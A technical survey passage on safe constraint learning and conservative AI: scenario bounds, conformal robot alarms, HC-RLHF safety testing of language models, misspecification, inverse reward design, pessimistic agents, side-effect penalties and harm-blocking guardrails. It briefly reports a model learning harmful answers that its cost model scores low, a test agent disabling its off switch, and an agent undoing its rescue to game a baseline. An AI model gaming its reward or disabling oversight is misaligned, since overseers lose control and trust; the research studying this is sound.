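A learner with a posterior over constraints can draw constraints from it and look for the best plan that satisfies them all. The scenario approach is a way to work out how many draws are enough. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) groups it with bounds like the one for rectangles, as statistical guarantees that conclusions from limited data also hold for unseen cases.

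The standard result applies to convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Suppose $v$ numbers describe the plan and it satisfies $N$ independently drawn constraints. The probability that the draws were so unrepresentative that the plan would break more than a share $\varepsilon$ of new ones is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{v-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

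At most $v$ of the sampled constraints determine the best plan. Removing any of the others would leave it unchanged, so they act as tests that the plan has passed.

Finding the tightest rectangle is a problem of this kind, with four numbers for its sides and the couriers' addresses as the samples. The scenario bound reduces the number of examples needed from 351 to 153. A path described by 20 numbers would need about 550 sampled constraints to meet the same 5 per cent limits.

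The constraints are drawn at random, and the guarantee requires those draws to be independent, but successive MCMC samples are not. Convexity also fails when there is an obstacle, because paths to its left and right can both be safe while their average runs through it. This is one reason Chou and colleagues' planners had no guarantee with their 100 samples.

Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee applies to constraints drawn from the posterior, not to the true constraint. If a designer's prior gives Z only a 1 per cent chance of being forbidden and the demonstrations don't change that, a plan that uses Z can meet a 5 per cent limit and still violate the true constraint every time if Z is in fact forbidden.

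### Calibrating a warning from a few human stops

Conformal prediction doesn't depend on a posterior or on a shape for the forbidden region, but it does need examples of unsafe behaviour. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, get these from a person who watches the robot, usually in simulation:

1. The person stops a run as soon as it looks unsafe. The state at that moment is an error state.
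2. For each of the $N$ error states, the program measures the distance to the nearest other one.
3. It sorts these distances and takes the $k$-th smallest as its radius $r$, where $k=\lceil(1-\varepsilon)(N+1)\rceil$.
4. When the robot is later in use, the program raises an alarm if the robot comes within $r$ of any recorded error state.

With 25 error states and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $k$ is 24, so $r$ is the second-largest distance. If the next error state comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 26, so the chance that it lies within $r$ is at least 24 in 26, or 92 per cent. The smallest miss rate the method can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, which is 3.8 per cent with 25 error states. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1 per cent takes 99 error states.

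The guarantee limits only missed alarms, so a program that always raised the alarm would also satisfy it. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues subtract the distance to the nearest safe state, and the guarantee still holds.

In the first simulation, a quadcopter with no information about four obstacles crashed in 52 per cent of runs. With an alarm based on 25 error states and $\varepsilon=0.2$, none of 50 test runs ended in a collision. In another test, a quadcopter had to fly through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 of them. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit with every image representation tested.

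The guarantee can fail once the robot starts using the learned region to plan. When Feldman and colleagues made the quadcopter treat the region as an obstacle, it still crashed in 32 per cent of runs. Avoiding the region changed where the quadcopter flew, so its remaining crashes happened in places the region didn't cover, mostly at the corners of obstacles. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, crashes fell to 14 per cent in one set of 50 runs when the quadcopter kept its original controller until the alarm went off and then steered towards a recorded safe flight.

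If every crash came from a missed alarm, the crash rate would be at most $0.1\times 52$ per cent, or about 5 per cent. The modified controller's crash rate was close to such limits on average over 20 repetitions, but there is no proof that it will always be, because the robot can also crash after an alarm. The researchers then flew a real quadcopter 30 times. It avoided some of the behaviour the person had objected to, such as flying through a ladder, although its danger score occasionally crossed the threshold.

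New kinds of failure also weaken the guarantee. If a type of crash missing from the data makes up 10 per cent of later errors, a guaranteed detection rate of 90 per cent can fall to about 72 per cent. In a simulation where the recorded errors came from only one side of the room, the alarm missed many more crashes when the quadcopter started on the other side. When the data included some errors from both sides, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5 per cent even if the proportion from each side changed.

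The guarantee is also an average over possible datasets, so an alarm built from a particular set of 25 error states may perform worse than the guarantee. To use the method on the delivery routes, a dispatcher would first have to watch simulated deliveries and stop the unlawful ones.

### Testing a language model before release

A designer can also train a policy by any method and then test it on data not used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. People compare pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The researchers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model, which scores how harmful it is.

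Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. It trains the language model to be helpful while keeping the average harm score below a limit, with a safety margin to make passing the test more likely. It then has the model answer the $m$ test prompts and subtracts the limit from each harm score. If $\bar g$ is the average of the results and $s$ their standard deviation, the model passes if

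$$\bar g+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\ \le\ 0.$$

Here $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, so the left side is an upper confidence bound on the true average. If the model fails the test, HC-RLHF returns no model. For example, suppose the sample average is 0.3 below the limit, the standard deviation is 4 and $\delta=0.1$. With 100 test prompts, the upper bound is 0.22 above the limit and the model fails, but with 400 the bound is 0.04 below the limit and the same model passes.

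Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability, over the random choice of prompts and answers, that HC-RLHF returns a model whose average harm score is above the limit is at most $\delta$. They assume that the test average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. People who reword harmful requests to get around the model's safeguards would break the second assumption.

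The constraint is also soft, meaning that it limits the average score rather than the score of each answer. If the limit is 0, a model that scores −1 on 99 per cent of answers and 50 on the rest averages −0.49, so it satisfies the constraint even though one answer in a hundred is very harmful. And because returning no model counts as safe, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the designer gets a useful model.

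In 30 trials with a small open model and $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This is only just enough to support the claim, since 30 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average harm but has no final test. HC-RLHF met all five of the limits tried, while Safe RLHF met only the three loosest, but the researchers ran each method only once per limit.

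The most serious gap is that training and testing use the same cost model. Testing on new prompts can reveal that a language model has overfitted to the training prompts, but not that it has learned to write harmful answers that the cost model scores low. A different judge can provide some evidence about the second problem. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties.

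## Detecting and correcting wrong assumptions

A learner can do every calculation correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion if its assumptions are false. In the delivery-route example, every candidate allows Y. Suppose Y crosses an old bridge that is closed to vehicles over 3.5 tonnes. Every courier drove a van weighing about 2 tonnes, but today's load brings the robot's weight to 4 tonnes. The learner has no variable for weight, so it puts the probability that Y is allowed at 1, and the robot drives onto the bridge.

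Cautious decision rules such as worst-case planning and CVaR don't help here, because no candidate contains a weight limit. For the same reason, the robot calculates that asking about a limit has zero value. If the designer had included a 20 per cent chance that Y has a weight limit, observing the couriers' light vans would not have changed that probability. With a penalty of 100, the robot would stay at the depot rather than risk Y, and asking about the limit would be worth $0.8\times 14$, or 11.2.

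Bayesian methods scale the hypotheses' probabilities to total 1 even when every hypothesis fits the data badly, so the best of a bad set can end up with a probability near 1. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct without considering whether any of them is.

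Many rules depend on circumstances. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a motorway, where the safe distance between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. A learner with no variable for weather, trained on recordings from dry days, would treat the dry-weather distance as safe in rain.

### Which error each wrong assumption causes

Most wrong assumptions can cause either over-restriction or violation, depending on the details.

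| What is wrong | Example of over-restriction | Example of violation |
|---|---|---|
| A feature or shape is missing | X is closed only in school hours, when all the recorded trips took place, so the robot avoids it all day | Y is closed to heavy vehicles, and all the recorded vans were light |
| The demonstrator model | Couriers avoid X from habit, or don't know it exists | The robot assumes couriers don't know about X, so it ignores the fact that they avoid it |
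| The dynamics | The robot believes Z has a travel cost of 5, so the couriers' choice of Y looks like evidence that Z is forbidden | The robot believes X has a travel cost of 7, so it sees nothing odd in the couriers' choice of Y |
| The demonstrations are unsafe | Rare | One courier drives illegally along Z, and the robot treats Z as allowed |

Unsafe demonstrations are especially damaging to a learner with hard constraints, because one illegal trip eliminates every candidate constraint that forbids it. Researchers have studied the other three kinds of error more, although much of the evidence concerns learned rewards rather than constraints.

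### Missing features

Some missing features concern other people or vehicles. According to *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (2025), existing methods assume that a robot operates alone, so they can't infer rules that depend on the positions of several agents, such as avoiding collisions.

Bobu and colleagues tested whether a robot can notice that it lacks a feature. Their robot learned preferences, represented by a vector $\theta$ of weights on known features. Most methods fix $\beta$, the number that describes how close to optimal the demonstrator is. This robot estimated it together with the weights:

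$$P(\theta,\beta\mid D)\ \propto\ P(D\mid\theta,\beta)\,P(\theta,\beta).$$

If some $\theta$ explains the demonstration well, the probability concentrates on that $\theta$ and a high $\beta$. If none does, the person seems to be acting almost at random under every $\theta$ the robot considers, so the inferred $\beta$ is low.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. The researchers tried four situations:

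- **Known feature:** People kept the cup away from the laptop. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct explanation.
- **Missing feature:** People kept the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had low confidence in every explanation, as it should.
- **Missing feature that resembles a known one:** People again avoided their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.
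- **Known feature that is hard to demonstrate:** People kept the cup close to the table. The mathematically best path drops to the tabletop at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. One demonstration gave no clear answer, although all 12 together did.

$\beta$ can therefore be low when the assumptions are right and high when they are wrong. In the third situation, combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, because other people had taken paths close to the laptop. Varied demonstrations can separate two features that coincide in a single demonstration. The couriers' records can't separate weight from other features, because every van was light.

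### The wrong model of the demonstrator

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person considered. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

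The researchers simulated this in four grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best path from one set of options, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mismatch. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options, so it is negative if the mistake helped.

| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
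|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

The average in the last row is high because of a few extreme cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In such cases, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot considers. The person had only bad paths to choose from and took the least bad, but the robot knew of much better ones and inferred that the person wanted to cross lava. More realistic mistakes can also do harm. The regret was 0.666 in a separate test where the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that the person had also considered stopping elsewhere.

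Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few. This tends to make a constraint learner too restrictive, because every legal shortcut the couriers don't know about will look forbidden. Assuming too few options makes violations more likely, because the learner discards real evidence. So the suggestion makes sense if violations are the more serious error.

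People also differ in how much risk they accept. *DIAL* (2025) lists biases from experts' attitudes to risk as a significant obstacle for current methods. If couriers stay two metres from a kerb when the rule requires only one, the learner may infer a two-metre rule.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a reward learner that assumes the demonstrator is exactly optimal is not robust to any error in that assumption, while one that assumes noisy optimality is robust to many kinds of error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even very mild errors in the demonstrator model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

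### Wrong dynamics

Errors about how the environment works can affect both learning and acting. During learning, they distort the comparison between what the demonstrator did and what would have been better. Zhang and colleagues analyse how errors in learned dynamics affect the recovered constraints. The 2022 misspecification paper proves that none of the standard demonstrator models is robust to wrong transition probabilities or a wrong discount factor.

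Dynamics can also change after learning. Suppose a robot has correctly learned that it must not touch a barrier, and its model predicts a braking distance of 2 metres. It starts to brake 3 metres away, but the road is wet and it needs 4 metres, so it hits the barrier. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) was an early attempt to train policies that keep to known constraints when the environment changes. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) warn in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy that met its constraints in training may easily break them in the real environment.

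When the constraint is learned too, both problems can occur together. The work on backward reachable tubes showed that the demonstrators' dynamics influence what they avoid. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that many demonstrator models leave too much ambiguity to guarantee that a learned reward will transfer if the dynamics change even slightly. A particular reward or constraint may still transfer well, but the designer can't assume that it will.

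In *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024), Xu and Liu found that a mismatch between training and deployment made the inferred constraints much less reliable and led to unsafe movements. Their algorithm, AR-ICRL, trains the agent against an opponent whose actions represent the effect of wrong dynamics. The agent learns a policy that stays safe despite the opponent, and the algorithm then adjusts the constraint until the agent behaves like the experts. They report that this works in both discrete and continuous environments. It protects only against disturbances that the opponent can imitate, and a stronger opponent is likely to make the agent slower or more hesitant in ordinary conditions.

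### Contradictions in the evidence

The clearest sign of a wrong assumption is an empty version space. Suppose the couriers' records show 20 trips by light vans along Y and 10 by heavy vans along Z, because of the bridge's weight limit, but the learner has no variable for weight. If it assumes exact optimality, the trips along Z imply that Y is forbidden, since Y is cheaper, while the trips along Y prove that it is allowed. No candidate constraint fits both groups of trips, so the designer knows that an assumption is wrong.

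Checking for an empty version space can reveal wrong assumptions only if those assumptions are strong enough for the data to contradict them. If a learner assumes only that demonstrators are safe, its version space never becomes empty, because the candidate constraint set that forbids nothing is consistent with every demonstration.

In a 2020 experiment by Chou and colleagues, a seven-jointed robot arm detected such a contradiction while moving from below a shelf to above it. Two demonstrations had proved that part of the shelf region was forbidden but left the full extent of the forbidden part uncertain. The learner assumed that this part was a single box, described by six parameters. The program sampled 100 possible boxes from the version space and planned a path that swung out around the uncertain region.

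On the way, the arm bumped into a box on the lower shelf that was missing from its model. The arm had no touch sensors, but it could detect when a joint exceeded its torque limit, which meant that something was pressing on the arm beyond that joint. The program then sampled 300 points on the end effector, the tool at the end of the arm, and recorded that at least one of them was in a forbidden place. It also recorded the space the arm had already passed through as free.

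No single box could explain the demonstrations, the contact and the free space together, so the program added a second box, which raised the number of parameters to 12, and recomputed the version space. It then drew 100 new candidates and planned a path further from the shelf, and the arm reached its goal.

| Planner | Total joint movement (radians) |
|---|---|
| With demonstrations and boxes | 8.19 |
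| Without demonstrations or boxes | 18.24 |
| Optimistic | 143.31 |

The planner without demonstrations or boxes learned only about the places it touched, so it bumped into the shelf several more times. The optimistic planner treated every path segment as free until it hit something, and it inferred nothing about neighbouring segments. When the researchers replaced the computed demonstrations with imperfect ones that a person gave in virtual reality, the arm again added a second box after the collision and finished with a total of 7.78 radians.

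The experiment covers only one task, and the 18.24 figure doesn't separate the saving due to the demonstrations from the saving due to the boxes. The arm also had to hit something before the program could detect its mistake, which is acceptable for a slow arm next to a shelf but not for a car near pedestrians. Adding a second box is only one way to resolve the contradiction. A faulty torque sensor could also have emptied the version space, and the program would then have added an obstacle that didn't exist.

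### Testing predictions and probabilities

A learner that assumes noisy optimality doesn't encounter such contradictions, because it can explain almost any trip as a mistake. With $\beta=1$ and the same 30 trips, it assigns almost all its probability to the candidate in which X is forbidden and Y and Z are open to everyone. But that candidate predicts that couriers will take Z on only 1.8 per cent of trips, and they took it on a third.

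The standard way to detect such a poor fit is to learn from some of the demonstrations and test how well the learned model predicts the rest. If the designer holds back 15 trips and 5 of them went along Z, the model assigns a probability of about 1 in 200,000 to 5 or more trips going that way. Estimating $\beta$, as Bobu and colleagues do, would also reveal the problem, because the estimate would fall to about 0.17.

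Neither test identifies the cause, since careless couriers would produce the same pattern. The designer can look for it by comparing the badly predicted trips with the others. If the records include weight, the designer will quickly see that every heavy van took Z. For a version space, the equivalent test is to check whether a held-back demonstration enters a state the learner has marked as guaranteed-unsafe. This never happens if the assumptions are right, so a single case disproves at least one of them.

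A calibration check tests the robot's stated probabilities. Suppose the robot plans 100 trips and gives each a 95 per cent chance of obeying the rules. If those probabilities are right, about five trips will break a rule, and the chance of 12 or more doing so is about 0.4 per cent. A dispatcher can judge the plans before the robot carries them out, so that the test doesn't require breaking any rules.

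Averages can hide serious errors. Suppose a learner gives each of 100 trips a 95 per cent chance of being legal. If the 95 trips with light loads are all legal and the 5 with heavy loads are all illegal, the estimate is right overall but badly wrong for heavy loads. Designers should therefore check calibration separately for different vehicles, times and places. In simulation, they should also test the learner on rules from outside its hypothesis class, because constraints drawn from the learner's own belief, like those in Chou and colleagues' quadrotor test, can't show that the belief is wrong.

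Designers can also run the inference with different assumptions and compare the results. On the delivery routes, learners with different demonstrator models give different results for X, so the designer should check how competent the couriers are. Matching results are weaker evidence, because the learners may share a wrong assumption. For example, if none had a variable for weight, all of them would permit Y for a heavy vehicle.

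### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a richer hypothesis class. If each route can be open or closed separately for light and heavy vehicles, Y becomes undetermined for heavy loads, which is correct. But the number of possible sets of prohibitions rises from 8 to 64, and the robot needs separate evidence about heavy vehicles on every route. Richer classes also make the remaining errors harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues warn that an expressive model can explain almost any single demonstration, so the robot may need many varied demonstrations to reveal that no hypothesis fits them all.

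Another remedy is to give the demonstrations less weight. A tempered likelihood raises the probability of the data to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(C\mid D)\ \propto\ P(D\mid C)^{\eta}\,P(C).$$

With $\eta=1/3$, three trips count as one. On the original routes with $\beta=0.5$, this reduces the probability that X is forbidden from 0.98 to 0.78, which allows more for the possibility that the couriers avoid X from habit. However, tempering weakens sound evidence as much as faulty evidence. It also can't restore a candidate with a likelihood of zero, so Y stays open to heavy vehicles.

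For learned preferences, estimating $\beta$ has a similar effect to tempering. At $\beta=0$ every hypothesis fits the data equally well, so the robot keeps its prior beliefs. With hard prohibitions, a low $\beta$ can instead make the robot more confident, because it strengthens the evidence that routes the couriers never took are forbidden. After three trips along Y, the probability that Z is forbidden is 0.59 at $\beta=0.5$ but 0.87 at $\beta=0$.

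The designer can also add a hypothesis that none of the candidates is right. Suppose this hypothesis starts with a probability of 5 per cent and predicts that couriers will take each route equally often. With $\beta=1$, the 20 trips along Y and 10 along Z raise its probability to 99.8 per cent. However, the designer has to choose what the hypothesis predicts, and the hypothesis gives the robot no plan to follow. If all 30 trips had gone along Y, its probability would have fallen almost to zero, and the robot would still have driven its heavy load onto the bridge.

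Bobu and colleagues tested a version of this idea with people who corrected a robot arm by pushing it. For each push, the robot estimated the probability that one of its known features explained the correction. It did this by comparing the force of the push with the smallest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount. For example, someone who turns a cup upright may also move it slightly towards the table, but a much gentler push would have done that, so the person probably wanted something else. The less likely it was that a known feature explained the push, the less the robot learned from it.

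In a study with 12 participants, this reduced regret when people corrected a feature the robot lacked ($p=0.001$) and made no significant difference when the robot knew the feature. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour, but they did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task, because a robot that ignores a correction doesn't learn what the person wanted.

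The last remedy is a fallback policy for when the model fails. Freedman and colleagues recommend returning to a safe baseline whenever a person makes a choice that the robot's model had ruled out. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask when its confidence in every explanation is low. Both fallbacks must be safe even under the rule missing from the robot's model. False alarms also waste time. In the laptop test, 2 of the 12 demonstrations did not produce high confidence even though the robot's model included the relevant feature.

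For the heavy load, the fallback needs a different trigger, because nothing in the couriers' records looks wrong. The designer can list ways the robot's situation might differ from the couriers', such as weight, vehicle height, season and time of day. The robot then falls back whenever one of these is outside the recorded range. At 4 tonnes, it would phone the dispatcher before crossing the bridge. A long list will often stop the robot needlessly, since most differences don't matter, but a short list may leave out one that does.

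## Using caution about the forbidden as a general safety strategy

Some AI safety researchers propose a general strategy of caution, in which an AI that is unsure what is forbidden does only what it has good reason to think is permitted. This extends the tightest rule from a delivery robot to far more capable systems, whose designers can't list everything they would object to. The main versions of the strategy differ in what the system is uncertain about and how it acts when unsure.

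### Conservative concepts

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) starts with the meaning of the task. Suppose a designer shows a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asks it to make screwdrivers. The simplest concept that separates the two groups may also cover extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make but useless. The narrowest concept covers only the 10,000 examples, and since the system can't copy any of them exactly, it would conclude that it can't make a screwdriver. A conservative concept should lie between the two and lead to a fairly ordinary screwdriver.

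One option is to classify only unambiguous cases and ask a person about the rest. "Knows What It Knows" learning, a 2008 framework, does this by keeping a set of plausible hypotheses, much like a version space, and classifying an object only if they all agree. For example, if one hypothesis sorts photographs by the type of tank they show and another by brightness, the system asks about any new photograph on which the two disagree.

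Under certain conditions, such a learner makes no critical errors and asks a limited number of questions. But one of its hypotheses must be correct, and efficient algorithms exist only for simple hypothesis classes. Without a correct hypothesis, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Taylor et al. admit that nobody has yet worked out what makes a concept reasonably conservative.

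### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat this reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it.

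The robot assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well on the map she had in mind. If her true preferences have weights $w^*$, the probability that she writes down the weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the map without lava, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a path $\xi$, and $\pi$ gives the paths a robot following $\tilde w$ would take. As before, $\beta$ measures how competent the person is. On a map without lava, a reward that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so Alice's choice is no evidence either way. The robot's belief about lava stays at its prior, just as optimal couriers leave its belief about Z unchanged.

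The robot then samples possible true rewards and plans for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways to pick the worst. Suppose one sample penalises lava by 10, another penalises ice by 10, and a path crosses both. Picking the worst sample for the whole path gives a score of −10, while picking the worst sample at each step gives −20. The second method was much more robust, probably because the first needs a single sample that penalises every dangerous terrain.

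Worst-case planning also needs a baseline to compare each path with. If the baseline is staying in place, the robot tends not to move when it is very uncertain. Typical behaviour on the training map worked best as the baseline in the experiments.

The test maps were 5 per cent lava. When the robot could identify each terrain directly, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took Alice's reward literally sometimes drove through it. The method also worked fairly well from raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets processed the readings first, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

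Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot also avoids good surprises. If Alice had never thought of a giant pot of gold, the robot would go around it. They expect robots will need to use their uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

### Pessimism about how the world works

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that is uncertain about its whole environment. It has a list of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, and calls this set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$. (This $\beta$ measures pessimism, not the competence of a demonstrator.) It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

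$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is right.

An agent this cautious would explore very little, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. To decide when, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. The mentor chooses the action if the mentor's behaviour looks better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is worth zero whatever the agent does.

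Let $E$ be any event that has never happened. The main safety theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time:

$$P\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world model $\mu$. The proof compares $\mu$ with a model $\mu_E$ that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number $c_E$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$.

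1. Until $E$ happens, the two models predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities.
2. The set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ leaves out models with a total probability below $1-\beta$. If $\mu_E$ is more probable than that, the set must include it.
3. According to $\mu_E$, a plan that causes $E$ now is worth nothing. The agent therefore chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst case of zero, lets the mentor act.
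4. Misleading evidence could make $\mu$ less probable, and $\mu_E$ with it. But the chance that the probability of $\mu$ ever falls to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$. Choosing $k$ so that $\mu_E$ only just stays in the set gives the bound.

If $w(\mu)$ is 1 per cent and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999999. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can help by raising the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

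The theorem doesn't require anyone to define $E$ or even be able to recognise it, which is a major strength in a safety guarantee. But it assumes that the agent's models include both the true world and one in which $E$ ends all reward, and that real rewards never fall below some positive amount. It doesn't rule out the mentor causing $E$, and it no longer applies once $E$ has happened.

The bound also depends on how probable the agent initially considers a world in which $E$ ruins everything, not on whether $E$ is actually harmful. If the prior favours simple models, an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a complicated catastrophe will also avoid many simple and harmless novelties. On the delivery routes, such an agent would probably not drive along Z until the mentor had done so.

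Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between actions worth 1 and 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to pick the better action more than half the time. But the proofs don't bound how long this takes, and nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of models.

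### Penalising side effects

Another approach leaves the rules aside and discourages the agent from changing more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty that compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, which represents what would have happened otherwise:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

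$R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 for impossible to 1. The penalty is the average loss of access to all the states in $\mathcal{S}$. If breaking a vase puts 30 out of 100 states permanently out of reach and has no other effect, the penalty is 0.3. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more.

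The choice of baseline matters just as much. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change. Another agent, whose baseline was a world in which it had never acted, rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both problems.

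Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In a slightly simplified form, the agent maximises

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, $Q_i$ is the reward the agent could still earn if it switched to goal $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The goals can be random, since spilling paint or breaking equipment makes many goals harder, probably including what the designers really want. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough.

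The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can pursue almost any goal for longer, so it receives a penalty. In tests, an agent using the simplest version of the method still disabled the switch because it looked only one step ahead.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns. It earned nothing for leaving green patterns alone, but disturbing any of them counted as a side effect. The table compares an ordinary agent with one that uses the method and a single learned auxiliary goal.

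| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while random cells appear | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

An agent can preserve its ability to pursue other goals and still violate a prohibition. A robot that drives along Z and back leaves everything as reachable as before, so it incurs almost no penalty even if Z is forbidden. These penalties suit rules against breaking things but do little for rules about privacy, trespass or consent, where a violation may leave no physical trace.

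### Blocking actions that may cause harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a separate guardrail that estimates how likely each action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence, when one expert is right but no one knows which. The average of the experts' estimates may understate the risk, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

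Because theories differ in how plausible they are, the guardrail consults only some of them. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all the more probable ones. Call the resulting set $\mathcal{I}^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

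$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in\mathcal{I}^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau)$$

for every action and situation $x$, at every time.

They tested this in a game with ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. Some features raised the average reward and others had no effect, but the agent didn't know which. To imitate a business in which profit conflicts with safety, a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that used the average prediction.

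A strong guarantee is so restrictive here because of the theorem's condition. All 1,024 possible sets of useful features are equally likely at first, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005. At that level, the guardrail initially takes into account all 1,024 theories, including one in which every feature raises the reward.

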